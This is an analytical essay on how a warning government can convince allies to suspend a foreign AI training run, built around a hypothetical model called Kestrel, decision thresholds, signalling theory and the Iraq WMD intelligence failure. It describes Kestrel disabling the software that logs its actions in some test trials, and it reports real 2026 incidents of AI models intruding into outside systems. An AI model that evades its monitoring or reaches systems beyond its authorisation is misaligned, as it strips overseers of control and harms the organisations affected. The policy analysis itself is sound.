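# Persuading allies of an AI emergency with shared intelligence and technical evidence

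## What the warning government claims and what it asks of allies

Governments often ask their allies to act on information the allies did not gather themselves, for example by expelling diplomats or imposing sanctions. A warning about artificial intelligence (AI) would be another such request. One state, the warning government, concludes that somebody is building an AI system too dangerous to finish, and it asks friendly governments to help stop the work. The allies must then judge, often within days, a technical claim that rests partly on secret sources.

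Suppose a developer in a country outside the alliance is training a model called Kestrel on 60,000 specialised chips. It owns 36,000 at home and rents the other 24,000 in a data centre in an allied country. Training is in its ninth week and has six weeks to go. The warning government's intelligence service has read messages between the developer's engineers and obtained the results of one internal test. In 3 of 40 trials, the model switched off the software that recorded its actions. The engineers do not know why, and further training has not removed the behaviour. The warning government concludes that the developer may be unable to control the finished model. It asks the ally to suspend the 24,000 rented chips for thirty days and to answer within five days.

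### The nearest real cases

As of early December 2026, no government is known to have asked its allies to halt a training run because the model might be dangerous, though a private request could have gone unreported. A few events partly resemble such a request.

The closest example in form concerns Thailand. In Hindustan Times' *US curbs open up to scrutiny key pathway Chinese AI labs use*, the policy analyst Ryan Fedasiuk recalled a White House statement that the Chinese developer Moonshot had trained its Kimi K3 model on servers there. The US government had therefore publicly named a model, a developer and a host country, but its concern was Chinese access to advanced American chips, and the remedy was a licensing rule for overseas data centres.

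In June 2026 the US government acted quickly and across borders over an alleged danger from AI models that had already been released. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company received an order at 5:21 pm on 12 June barring all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, then its most advanced models. Anthropic switched both off for every customer to comply. LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access* reported that a US official confirmed the order. The News International's *Why did Trump just cut allied nations off from Anthropic AI?* (2026) pointed out that the order covered Canada, France, Germany, Britain, Japan and Italy like everyone else, so Washington shut its allies out instead of enlisting them.

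Developers have also voluntarily paused training for safety reasons. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, described one such pause in September. On 30 November Anthropic postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that no incident had prompted the delay, according to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model*. These pauses show that a developer can stop training and resume it, but they provide little evidence of how one government persuades another. That evidence comes from outside AI, from the American case against Iraq before 2003, the British case against Russia after the Salisbury poisoning of 2018, and the warnings that preceded Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

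### What there is to stop

A training run is the computation that produces or improves an AI model, using many chips for weeks or months. Its largest stage is pretraining, which builds the model's basic abilities from a large amount of data. Lin explains in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* that post-training then refines how the model performs particular tasks. A frontier model is one at or near the highest capability reached at the time.

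Training produces a set of numbers, called weights, and whoever holds them can run the model. During training, developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, so that they can recover from a fault or test the model before it ends. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. The result of 3 trials in 40 comes from an evaluation of one of Kestrel's checkpoints.

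The warning government is in a hurry because a model is easier to stop during training than after its weights have been copied. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) estimates that training a frontier model takes 10,000 or 100,000 chips, while a single cluster of a few chips can run the result. The weights of the largest openly available models come to about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. A government can find and switch off a building full of chips, but it is much less likely to find every copy of a file.

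### Five propositions

The ally is right to suspend the chips only if five claims are true. The run must exist where the warning government says it does. The model must have, or be about to have, a named capability or behaviour. The developer's safeguards must be inadequate, the resulting harm must cross borders, and the suspension must reduce that harm in time. Evidence for one of these claims may not support another.

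The run's existence is the easiest claim to establish because frontier training uses so much space and electricity. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* says outsiders can verify the amount and location of computing power now or in the near future. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, adds that satellite data often reveal a site's power supply, and that a one-gigawatt cluster makes economic sense for few uses other than frontier training. In the Kestrel case, the ally can also read the rental contract and the electricity meter. But the meter shows only that the chips are busy, and the customer might be using them to serve a finished chatbot. The Board acknowledges that tamper-detecting power meters cannot show what is being computed.

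Claims about capability and behaviour need evidence from inside the training run. According to the same brief, current techniques cannot reliably verify a frontier model's inner workings for another party. Belfield suggests an indirect check. The run's length, computing power, dataset size and the developer's predicted capability should be consistent with one another, and a mismatch is a reason to ask questions. He also accepts that training produces surprises. A claim about what Kestrel will do in six weeks is therefore a forecast, and the behaviour seen in 3 of 40 trials could become common by then or disappear.

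Naming the capability matters because an outsider with access to the checkpoint can then rerun forty trials, rather than having to accept the word "dangerous" on trust. In the case of the June order, the letter to Anthropic gave no details of the security concern. Once the company had seen a demonstration of the method for getting round Fable 5's safeguards, it could answer that the method had turned up a few minor software flaws, which were already known and which other public models could find without such a method. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but a government laboratory could repeat the comparison.

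To show that safeguards are inadequate, the warning government needs to know how the developer monitors the model during training, who can reach the weights, and how well the site is protected against theft. Usually only the developer has those records. The government also needs a standard to judge them by. Anthropic argued in June that testers, including the US government, had attacked Fable 5's safeguards for thousands of hours without finding a broadly effective way around them. It also said that probably no developer could achieve perfect resistance, and that Washington's standard would halt essentially all new releases if it applied to everyone. An ally might accept every test result on Kestrel and still doubt that its developer was any worse than the companies at home. The events of 2026 would add to that doubt. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*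 lists intrusions into outside organisations by models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, several of them during security tests that went wrong.

Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reported one of the year's incidents, in which Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI model had gained unauthorised access to files on a government website. The incident shows that a model trained in one country can reach computers in another, but not how bad the harm would be. The warning government would still have to describe how Kestrel could lead to serious damage, which might come through agents acting over the internet or through stolen weights. Barnett stresses a slower route, in which a model that is not itself catastrophic speeds up AI research enough to produce a successor that is.

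The last proposition depends on arithmetic, not on how dangerous Kestrel is. The ally's data centre supplies 40 per cent of the chips. If the pace of training is proportional to the number of chips, a thirty-day suspension delays the developer by twelve days. The delay is shorter if the developer finds replacement chips, and the UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that developers can rent capacity in other jurisdictions. A twelve-day delay may be worthwhile if it is used for inspections or negotiations. However, it does not affect checkpoints that already exist, and Barnett thinks it could be infeasible to prove to other states that a developer has deleted every copy of a model.

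Broader restrictions delay a developer more, but they also take longer to work. Lin reports that a person familiar with Moonshot's operations expected the gap between its major releases to grow from about six months to more than a year if it lost all overseas computing. The American rule that might cause this took effect on 19 November 2026, but it gives some existing operators until 17 February 2027 to obtain permission, and Kestrel would be finished by then.

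Doubts about the five propositions also compound. If an ally gives each one an 80 per cent chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones are true, its estimate for the whole case is about 33 per cent. Whether that is enough to act on depends on what the ally stands to lose by acting and by waiting. The ally has good reason to ask which proposition is weakest, because it could not learn this from a single overall statement of confidence.

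### Who holds the evidence

If Kestrel belonged to a company in the warning government's own country, that government could simply demand the facts. The United States has begun to do so. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the new US force has told AI developers to report incidents. The arrangement with a foreign data centre is also realistic. TechRadar's *'We're going to keep it all in this country'* mentions Google's plan to invest $15 billion in Finland, and plans by Meta and Anthropic to build in Canada.

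The evidence would be good, but the ally would want to know why a government with power over the company needed help from abroad. The ally might also have trouble checking the evidence. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, depends on developers' willingness to provide them. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from AISI until American officials had reviewed them, and Anthropic did not supply its Mythos 5.1, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models* reports that Washington dropped the request in October. Washington also declined to back a French proposal for a G7 group that would test models and share information on incidents, according to UA.News' *US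 did not support France’s initiative on advanced AI safety*. An ally's independent view of an American run may therefore depend on the government that issues the warning.

If the developer is a company on the ally's soil, the ally is better placed than the warning government to investigate. It can send inspectors, question the engineers and use its own courts. The warning government may only need to supply a lead, such as the week of the worrying test, and the ally can find the rest. Explaining how the warning government got the lead is awkward, since it may reveal that it has been reading the messages of a company in a friendly country.

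Kestrel, as first described, belongs to a developer in a third state, which neither government can compel to produce anything. The warning government has its intercepted messages and its test result, the ally has the records of one data centre, and neither can see most of what happens on the other 36,000 chips. This is the situation in which the ally must take most on trust. The ally may also ask whether anyone has raised the matter with the third state directly. Such an approach is plausible, since Condon reported that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in September to share information on AI dangers.

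### Accepting the facts and refusing the request

Raw intelligence consists of intercepts, images, documents or agents' reports. An assessment is the judgement that analysts draw from them, with a stated degree of confidence. For Kestrel, the engineers' messages and the test log are raw intelligence, and "The developer probably cannot control this model" is an assessment. Analysts have to make several inferences to get from one to the other, and these could be wrong. The log might come from a deliberately hostile test, and the engineers who wrote the messages might not be the ones who understand the problem.

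People can disagree about the same evidence. HeadTopics' *AI Chatbot Error Nearly Sparked US-China Military Standoff Over Ship* recounts that Barack Obama's advisers had substantially the same data before the 2011 raid on Osama bin Laden's compound, yet gave differing judgements. The article's main story shows the opposite danger, that a conclusion is passed on without the evidence behind it. An American analyst reportedly relied on a chatbot that wrongly judged a Chinese ship to be carrying nuclear materials, and aircraft were in the air to intercept it before anyone caught the mistake. An ally that receives only the conclusion has little chance of finding such an error.

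An ally may accept the assessment and still reject the remedy. It may lack the legal power to cut off service to a paying customer, fear retaliation from the developer's home state, or decide that twelve days are not worth the dispute. Amodei takes the dangers of AI seriously enough to delay his own company's training, but KTVU quotes him calling a general halt "both infeasible and undesirable".

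The ally may also suspect the warning government's motive. TechRadar reports that Trump has threatened a "tremendous tax" on American companies that build data centres abroad, and Condon reports that he has said of the US lead over China, "we're going to keep it that way". If a government with those stated aims asked an ally to shut down foreign computing on safety grounds, the ally could believe the whole test log and still wonder who would gain from the delay.

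## How sure an ally must be before it acts

The probability at which an ally should act on the warning about Kestrel depends on how much it would lose by suspending the chips if the warning is false, and by waiting if it is true. Because the loss from waiting may be far larger, that probability can be well below 50 per cent.

Weather forecasters have long used a simple method for decisions of this kind. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (Roulston and Smith, 2004) illustrates it with Aesop's fable. If six villagers run to the hillside, each loses an hour's work worth $10, or $60 in all. If they stay at home and there is a wolf, they lose three sheep worth $200 each, or $600 in all. Running is therefore worthwhile whenever the chance of a wolf is above 60/600, or 10 per cent.

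### The action threshold

The fable assumes that villagers who run always save the sheep. Suspending chips may remove only part of the danger, so the ally needs one more term. Let p be the probability that the run is dangerous, H the harm if it is dangerous and nobody interferes, C the cost of acting, and r the share of the risk that acting removes. An ally that waits expects to lose pH. An ally that acts pays C and still expects to lose p(1 − r)H, the part of the risk that remains. Acting is cheaper when C + p(1 − r)H is less than pH, which simplifies to:

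p > C / (rH)

The right-hand side is the action threshold, p*, the lowest probability of danger at which acting is better for the ally than waiting. For Kestrel, r reflects one of the five propositions, that a suspension would work in time, and p covers the other four.

Suppose that losing control of a model like Kestrel would cost the ally $100 billion (all figures here are invented). The warning government might ask for a two-week pause, which costs the ally $2 billion in compensation, lost business and retaliation, and halves the risk by giving engineers time to find the fault. The pause is worth its cost if the probability of losing control is above 2/(0.5 × 100), or 4 per cent. Or the government might ask for a permanent shutdown, which costs $20 billion and removes 80 per cent of the risk. For the shutdown, the threshold is 20/(0.8 × 100), or 25 per cent. On the same evidence, the ally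 could be right to grant the pause and refuse the shutdown. Because the evidence needed depends on the request, a government with weak evidence should ask for something cheap and reversible.

The state seeking an ally's help must also ask for something that works. If Kestrel's developer could easily rent chips elsewhere, so that a $2 billion pause removed only 5 per cent of the risk, the ally's threshold for acting would rise to 40 per cent.

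The 25 per cent figure applies when the only alternative to a shutdown is doing nothing. If the ally could also choose a pause, a shutdown would cost $18 billion more and remove a further 30 per cent of the risk, which is worthwhile only if the probability is at least 18/30, or 60 per cent. Between 4 and 60 per cent, the pause is the better choice, even above 25 per cent, where a shutdown would also be better than doing nothing.

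### From a first guess to a judgement

To estimate p, the ally starts with a prior, which is its estimate before the warning arrives. Suppose it thinks that 2 per cent of training runs like Kestrel's are dangerous in the way described, or odds of 2 to 98. This is an informed guess, because nobody has a reliable count of such runs.

Each piece of evidence then multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose the warning government would raise the alarm for 90 per cent of dangerous runs, but also for 30 per cent of harmless ones, through error or self-interest. Its unsupported claim has a likelihood ratio of 3. The odds become 6 to 98, a probability of about 5.8 per cent, which is enough to justify the two-week pause but far too little to justify the shutdown.

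Next, the ally's own laboratory obtains a checkpoint and reruns the forty trials. Suppose the worrying behaviour would appear in 80 per cent of such retests if the model were dangerous and in 8 per cent if it were not. A positive result then has a likelihood ratio of 10 and raises the odds of danger to 60 to 98, a probability of about 38 per cent. A shutdown is now better than doing nothing, but a longer pause is still better than a shutdown.

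A negative result would also be useful. Its likelihood ratio is 20/92, or about 0.22, which lowers the probability to 1.3 per cent, and the ally should then switch the chips back on. The retest has only about a one in eight chance of being positive. The warning government should say so when it asks for the pause, since otherwise a negative result will look like a failure.

These multiplications are valid only if each likelihood ratio takes account of the evidence already counted. Suppose two more governments tell the ally that Kestrel is dangerous, both relying on the warning government's report. They would repeat the claim whether it was true or false, so their statements have a likelihood ratio of 1 and the probability stays at 5.8 per cent. If the ally mistook the three statements for independent evidence, it would multiply by 3 three times and get 36 per cent, which passes the shutdown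 threshold without any new evidence. The same applies to a second report from the same source, as with the Iraqi informant behind most of the reporting on mobile biological laboratories. The ally can guard against this error by asking where each report originated.

Two careful allies can still disagree if they start from different priors. An ally with a prior of 0.5 per cent reaches only 1.5 per cent after the bare claim and 13 per cent after the retest, so it would refuse the pause at first and grant it later. It has made no mistake in reasoning, and repeating the original claim more forcefully should not change its answer. The warning government would do better to discuss the prior openly, for instance by comparing Kestrel with earlier models that behaved similarly in tests.

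### A claimant with something to gain

The bare claim's ratio of 3 assumed that the warning government would raise a false alarm over 30 per cent of harmless runs. If its own companies compete with Kestrel's developer, the ally might raise that estimate to 60 per cent. The ratio would then fall to 1.5 and the probability to 3 per cent, below the threshold for the pause. The ally can discount the warning in this way without deciding that the government is lying. A warning carries more weight when it goes against the government's own interest, such as a warning about its own most profitable developer.

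An ally often cannot tell which motive is behind another government's actions. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) describes several pressures behind Washington's handling of the restricted models, including anxiety about Chinese access and uncertainty about what the technology can do. Anthropic was also in a legal dispute with the US Department of War, which had labelled the company a supply-chain risk. The Commerce Department lifted the June restrictions in less than three weeks. It was hard to judge from abroad how much evidence, if any, the original order provided about the models.

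Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) models a better-informed sender reporting to a receiver whose preferences differ from the sender's. Economists call such messages cheap talk, because the sender gives up nothing by sending them. In the model, the sender divides the range of possibilities into intervals and in effect reveals only which interval the truth lies in. The more similar the two sides' preferences, the more informative the message can be.

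Suppose, for example, that the danger is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100. The ally wants its response to match the danger, while the government giving the warning always wants a response 10 points stronger, and each side's loss grows with the square of the gap between the response and the one it wants. If the ally believed exact figures, the government would report 60 when the truth was 50. The ally would expect this and discount the figure, and the government would then have a reason to exaggerate further. As a result, the ally can believe at most two messages, "below 30" and "above 30". If the government wanted a response only 5 points stronger, three messages would be credible. At 25 points or more, the ally would learn nothing from what the government said.

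The ally may therefore learn from a report of "grave danger" only that the danger is not small. A second government with different interests can help, provided it has its own evidence. *Multi Dimensional Diplomacy* (Trager, 2024) cites a result by the economist Battaglini that full disclosure becomes possible when there is more than one sender and the issue has several dimensions. The Kestrel claim has several. A government with no AI industry might be candid about the model's behaviour, while one that sells chips to the developer might be more reliable on how fast the developer could replace them.

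Evidence that an ally can check changes the problem more than extra opinions do. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with models in which a sender can withhold information but cannot lie. A test that the ally can rerun is close to the second case. The warning government could still hide ten tests in which Kestrel behaved well, but it could not invent the result that the ally sees. The ally should therefore ask how many tests there were and treat a refusal to answer as only mildly suspicious, since the government may be protecting a source.

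### Actions that a dishonest government would avoid

A government can also support its word with a costly signal. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two kinds. Leaders tie their hands when they expose themselves to a later penalty, such as anger at home, for failing to follow through. They sink costs when they take an expensive step at the outset, such as mobilising troops. In his model, leaders never bluff with either kind, though he acknowledged that this does not seem to hold in every real case.

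He also found that leaders do better on average by tying their hands, even though this raises the risk of war. The corresponding risk for an AI warning is that a president who has staked his reputation on Kestrel being dangerous will find it hard to accept a negative retest. He could commit himself to the evidence instead by promising in advance to publish the retest result and to withdraw the request if it is negative.

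The Georgetown research centre CSET applies two further kinds of costly signal to AI. A government bears installment costs in the future, as with continuing verification of AI systems. It bears reducible costs at the start but can offset them later, depending on what it does. CSET's example of a reducible cost is investment in AI models that are easier to interpret.

The ally should look for an action that would hurt a dishonest government more than an honest one, because heavy spending alone does not show honesty. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) examine how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They conclude that sunk costs would work poorly, because an aggressive state gains even more than a restrained one from seeming harmless and would accept those costs just as readily. Similarly, if stopping Kestrel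 would bring the warning government's companies $5 billion in business, the government could easily afford $50 million for an investigation and a summit, even if its warning were false.

Halting its own comparable runs first may be a good way for the government to show that its concern is sincere. A government that fears what the test log shows would lose some progress but reduce a danger it believes in, while one that only wants its companies to catch up with Kestrel's developer would lose the time it hoped to gain. The halt should begin before the ally answers and last at least as long as the suspension the government requests. In 2018, Britain similarly expelled Russian diplomats before its allies did.

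Such a halt is persuasive only if it interrupts work that the government plainly wanted to continue, and a government can make the halt look like a bigger sacrifice than it is. If its companies have just finished a training run, it loses little by banning the next one for a month. If they already lead, stopping everyone preserves their lead. The government might present a pause that a developer had already chosen, like the two by OpenAI and Anthropic in autumn 2026, as its own sacrifice. The ally would also need some way to confirm that the chips had stopped.

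A halt may also not last. Patell and Guest point out that a state's intentions can change because its decision-makers are replaced or revise their aims. An ally that expects a halt to end as abruptly as the June order did should give it less weight, or ask the government to agree in writing to a minimum length.

A deposit can serve the same purpose if the government loses it only when its warning is wrong. Patell and Guest discuss escrow, in which a state deposits assets that it forfeits if it breaks its commitment. The warning government could deposit $2 billion, the full cost of the two-week pause, and forfeit it to the ally if the retest is negative. A government that is 90 per cent sure the retest will be positive expects to lose $200 million, while one that knows its claim is false expects to lose nearly all of the $2 billion. The deposit would also reduce the ally's cost of acting,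 so the ally would not need to be as sure before acting. But a government that sincerely believes a mistaken report would make the deposit too, so escrow protects the ally against bluffing more than against error.

### How British and American analysts state probability

The ally is unlikely to receive a figure such as 5.8 per cent. Intelligence services usually express probability in standard phrases, partly because most of their judgements do not rest on numerical data. The UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) sets out seven such phrases in a "probability yardstick". American analysts follow Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), from ODNI, the office that oversees US intelligence agencies.

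| UK phrase | UK range | US phrase | US range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote chance | above 0 to about 5% | Almost no chance | 1–5% |
| Highly unlikely | about 10–20% | Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | about 25–35% | Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Realistic possibility | about 40% to under 50% | Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely or probable | about 55–75% | Likely | 55–80% |
| Highly likely | about 80–90% | Very likely | 80–95% |
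| Almost certain | about 95% to under 100% | Almost certain | 95–99% |

The British scale leaves gaps between its ranges and the American one does not, so the same estimate can sound different in the two systems. At 42 per cent, a British analyst would report a "realistic possibility" and an American one would write "unlikely". An ally that received both might think the two services disagreed.

For a decision about Kestrel, the larger difficulty is that the phrases can hide whether the probability has reached the threshold for acting. The American "unlikely" runs from 20 to 45 per cent, on both sides of the 25 per cent needed for a shutdown. The phrases also sound like advice. After the positive retest, when the probability is 38 per cent, an American analyst would still call the danger "unlikely", and a minister could easily take that as a reason to do nothing. At 4 per cent, where the pause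 begins to be worthwhile, the phrase would be "almost no chance". The warning government should give a numerical range next to the phrase and say that the range is a judgement, not a measurement.

Both systems separate confidence from probability. The UK government rates analytical confidence as high, moderate or low after considering the sources, the rigour of the analysis, and how complex and changeable the subject is. ODNI forbids analysts from putting a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence. A sound report on Kestrel might read: "The developer is unlikely to lose control of the model. We have low confidence in this judgement, because it relies on one test log." Low confidence means new evidence could easily change the estimate, which favours a short pause with a retest over a shutdown or a refusal to act.

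The American rules followed the well-known failure of the October 2002 estimate on Iraq's weapons, which, according to the National Intelligence University, was among those that used confidence language without explaining it. In 2004 Congress required better explanations of uncertainty, and the 2007 version of the directive put that into practice. The current version also tells analysts to weigh alternative explanations, particularly where an improbable event could have serious effects, and to name indicators that would change their judgement. An ally can ask for both in its first reply. If the warning government cannot say what finding would make it withdraw the claim, the ally has reason to doubt how carefully it was tested.

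### Objections to the threshold

The most obvious difficulty is that nobody agrees on H. If H is $10 billion instead of $100 billion, the threshold for the pause rises from 4 to 40 per cent, and the shutdown is not worth its cost even if the danger is certain. If H is $1 trillion, the threshold for the pause falls to 0.4 per cent, which is below the 2 per cent prior, so the ally would have to pause every run like Kestrel even without a warning. A claimant could therefore get almost any request granted by claiming a large enough harm.

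An ally can avoid much of this argument by calculating how large the harm must be to justify the pause. At a probability of 5.8 per cent, the two-week pause pays if the harm would exceed about $69 billion. After the positive retest, that threshold falls to $10.5 billion. Officials who cannot agree whether the worst outcome would cost $1 trillion or $50 trillion may still agree that it would cost more than $69 billion. However, they must estimate p for harm of that size rather than for any accident, because the most extreme outcomes usually deserve the lowest probabilities. The formula also treats a small chance of ruin as equal to a certain loss with the same average cost. A government might reasonably pay more than the average cost to avoid a disaster from which it could not recover.

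The second objection concerns false alarms. If the ally paused a run every time the probability reached 5.8 per cent, about 94 of every 100 pauses would turn out to be unnecessary. Although each pause would be a sensible decision, the public and the developers might soon stop cooperating. Suppose that pausing a harmless run does $3 billion of damage by weakening the response to later warnings. The ally's threshold then becomes (C + 3)/(rH + 3), or 5/53, which is about 9 per cent, so the bare claim no longer justifies a pause.

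The evidence on whether false alarms make people stop heeding warnings comes mostly from weather forecasting. *Cry Wolf Effect?* reports that an average of 75 per cent of American tornado warnings are false alarms, and notes that few studies have examined how the public responds. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* analysed American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 and found that, other things being equal, they killed and injured more people in areas with a higher share of false alarms. The effect on governments could be weaker because they have more time and expertise than a family deciding whether to shelter, but they also remember who embarrassed them with a false alarm.

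Roulston and Smith calculated when a forecaster should issue warnings if false alarms make people less likely to comply. In one simple version, where the compliance rate equals the probability threshold for issuing a warning, the best threshold is about 58 per cent, even if precautions cost almost nothing. This might be a reason for a government to wait until it is fairly sure before warning its allies, but waiting helps less when confident forecasts are rare. For rare events and users who are very intolerant of false alarms, a higher threshold reduced average costs by less than 5 per cent. AI emergencies probably fall into that category, and a government that waited for near certainty might never issue a warning in time.

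A government warning its allies would do better to state the probability and let each ally apply its own threshold. Roulston and Smith recommend this because a forecaster who says only yes or no has to guess users' costs and their tolerance of false alarms. People also seem to respond well to probabilities. *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?* found in an experiment that flat recommendations were less effective because their false certainty left them more exposed to the cry-wolf effect. Forecasts that combined a probability with a recommendation captured most of the benefits of both. For Kestrel, that would mean saying, "We put the danger at about 6 per cent, and we recommend a two-week pause because the disruption would be small compared with the harm."

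The formula also leaves out any value an ally places on its relationship with the warning government, and any fear of the consequences of refusing. If agreeing to the pause is worth $1 billion in goodwill, the net cost of acting falls from $2 billion to $1 billion and the threshold from 4 to 2 per cent. If the goodwill is worth $2 billion or more, the ally should agree even if it thinks the claim is baseless. Officials will weigh goodwill whether or not they write it down, but they should record it separately from their estimate of the danger. Otherwise they may raise that estimate to fit a decision they have made for diplomatic reasons.

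Goodwill also depends on how the government giving the warning has treated its allies. Chatham House reports that Anthropic offered the European Union access to Mythos in early June, after weeks of negotiation, and that the EU lost it days later because of the American order. Ferren writes in *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War* that Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, reportedly warned other G7 leaders that the ban showed the dangers of relying on American models. A government with that record would have less goodwill and would need better evidence for the same request.

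When allies act out of loyalty, their decisions are also less informative to countries that have not yet decided. If ten allies suspend chips, an eleventh can learn something from their choice if they examined the evidence and believed it, but almost nothing about Kestrel if they acted to please the warning government. The eleventh government should ask the others what they checked, and give little weight to how many signed.

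## Testing the case before sharing it, and the Iraq failure

An ally can apply the right threshold and still make the wrong decision if the report it receives is false, so the warning government has to test its case before sharing it. The best-documented failure to do this is the American and British case that Iraq was hiding weapons of mass destruction (chemical, biological and nuclear). American officials had noticed serious flaws in that case before the March 2003 invasion, but other governments heard a stronger version than the evidence supported.

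The Presidential Commission's 2005 *Case Study* is the fullest account of what went wrong on the American side. The commission, led by Laurence Silberman, a judge, and Charles Robb, a former senator, saw the documents behind the agencies' judgements and interviewed hundreds of current and former officials.

### From suspicion to the Security Council

Iraq had given analysts good reason to be suspicious. After the Gulf War of 1991 they discovered a nuclear programme far larger than any intelligence service had estimated, and in 1995 Iraq admitted that it had produced biological weapons. UN inspectors left in 1998, and American agencies learned little after that. The Presidential Commission thought it reasonable to suspect that Iraq still had weapons, but complained that the suspicion hardened until analysts wanted proof that Iraq did not have them.

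Britain published its case in a dossier on 24 September 2002. Tony Blair, the prime minister, wrote in the foreword that intelligence had established "beyond doubt" that Saddam Hussein was still producing chemical and biological weapons. The dossier also included claims that Iraq could use some of these weapons within 45 minutes of an order, and that it had sought uranium in Africa.

The American counterpart was a National Intelligence Estimate, the most authoritative joint judgement of the US intelligence agencies. These estimates normally take several months. On 9 September 2002 a senator asked for this one within three weeks, and the agencies settled the text in one long meeting. Earlier estimates had concluded that Iraq could have biological weapons. The new one stated with high confidence that Iraq had them, and with moderate confidence that it was rebuilding its nuclear programme.

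President George W. Bush used some of this material in his State of the Union address on 28 January 2003. The next day, according to *The Record on Curveball* (Prados, 2007), Secretary of State Colin Powell's staff began reviewing the evidence at CIA headquarters so that his 5 February presentation to the UN Security Council would include only reliable claims.

After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group searched the country and concluded that Iraq had destroyed its chemical stockpile in 1991, had probably destroyed the last of its biological agents by 1992, and had not tried to rebuild its nuclear programme.

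### Curveball's mobile laboratories

In November 1999 an Iraqi whom the Americans would call Curveball arrived in Munich and asked for asylum. He said he was a chemical engineer and told the German foreign intelligence service, the BND, that Iraq was making biological agents in mobile laboratories. The Germans passed his statements to the US Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which sent out almost 100 reports based on them between January 2000 and September 2001.

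The Americans could not question Curveball themselves. He spoke in English and Arabic, the Germans recorded his words in German, and the DIA translated the result back into English. DIA officials saw themselves as a "conduit" and left analysts to decide whether he was credible. Analysts at WINPAC, the CIA's centre for weapons intelligence, believed him because he gave detailed descriptions of equipment that could have worked.

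Doubts about Curveball appeared early. In May 2000 a Defense Department officer working at the CIA became the only American to meet him before the war. Curveball had a terrible hangover and spoke very good English, although the Germans had said he spoke none. In 2001 two foreign services pointed out that satellite images showed a wall across the path his mobile laboratories supposedly used. In April 2002 another service, although inclined to believe much of his story, told the CIA that some of his behaviour was typical of a fabricator.

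That autumn Tyler Drumheller, who ran the CIA's European division, asked a German representative for access to Curveball. By Drumheller's account, the German replied that Curveball was crazy and might be a fabricator, and that Germany would deny saying so. Years later the representative told former CIA director George Tenet that he had warned only that Curveball was a single source whom nobody could verify.

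On 19 December 2002 Drumheller's colleague Margaret Henoch argued at a CIA meeting that nobody had properly vetted Curveball and that the agency should not rely on him. A WINPAC analyst defended him just as firmly. The official who had called the meeting thought the analyst knew the case best, and he wrote in a summary the next day that American agencies had found Curveball credible "after an exhaustive review".

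Germany refused access again on 20 December. It allowed the United States to use the information publicly but did not vouch for it. Tenet later wrote that he had never seen the German letter and had only heard that the BND had cleared the material. On 27 January the CIA's station in Germany repeated that nobody had been able to verify the reports.

Drumheller says he then warned Tenet's deputy, John McLaughlin, in person, and Tenet by telephone on the night before Powell's speech. Both men deny it. The Presidential Commission did not settle whose memory was right, but it observed that the criticism became milder when officials put it in writing and as it moved up the hierarchy. It found no evidence that the doubts reached Powell, who told the Security Council that other sources had corroborated an eyewitness's account.

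That corroboration was weak. Three other informants had supplied one report each about mobile facilities. The DIA had declared one of them a fabricator in May 2002 but had not withdrawn his report, and analysts were using it again by July. Another took back his story in October 2003. The estimate had nevertheless attributed the claim to multiple sources. It had also called Curveball "credible", which apparently meant only that his account was technically plausible.

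The CIA finally questioned Curveball in March 2004. He could not explain the wall, which analysts had dismissed as a possible temporary structure meant to deceive satellites. Travel records also placed him outside Iraq at the time of a fatal accident he claimed to have witnessed there. The agency withdrew his reports two months later.

### The aluminium tubes

In 2001 American agencies learned that Iraq was trying to buy thousands of high-strength aluminium tubes. The CIA believed the tubes were for centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium. The Department of Energy, which had the US government's main nuclear expertise, argued that they were more likely to be bodies for 81-millimetre rockets. The State Department's intelligence bureau and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, agreed with the Department of Energy.

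Analysts could have checked the rocket explanation without a spy. Iraq had told inspectors in 1996 that it used tubes of the same alloy and dimensions in its rockets. The Army's experts on conventional weapons nevertheless told the CIA that the tubes were a poor choice for rockets. Their two main rocket analysts did not know the Iraqi rocket's dimensions. In September 2002 a CIA officer suggested obtaining the specifications of the Italian rocket that Iraq had copied. The agency refused, saying it had already judged the tubes to be for centrifuges.

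Analysts even treated the price of Iraq's aluminum tubes as evidence of a secret purpose. Iraq had reportedly paid up to $17.50 per tube, but an American manufacturer quoted the Department of Energy $19.27 for a tube with looser tolerances. When Iraq said that the tubes were for rockets, the CIA called this a cover story. The Presidential Commission concluded that analysts had made their theory almost impossible to disprove by counting contrary evidence as support.

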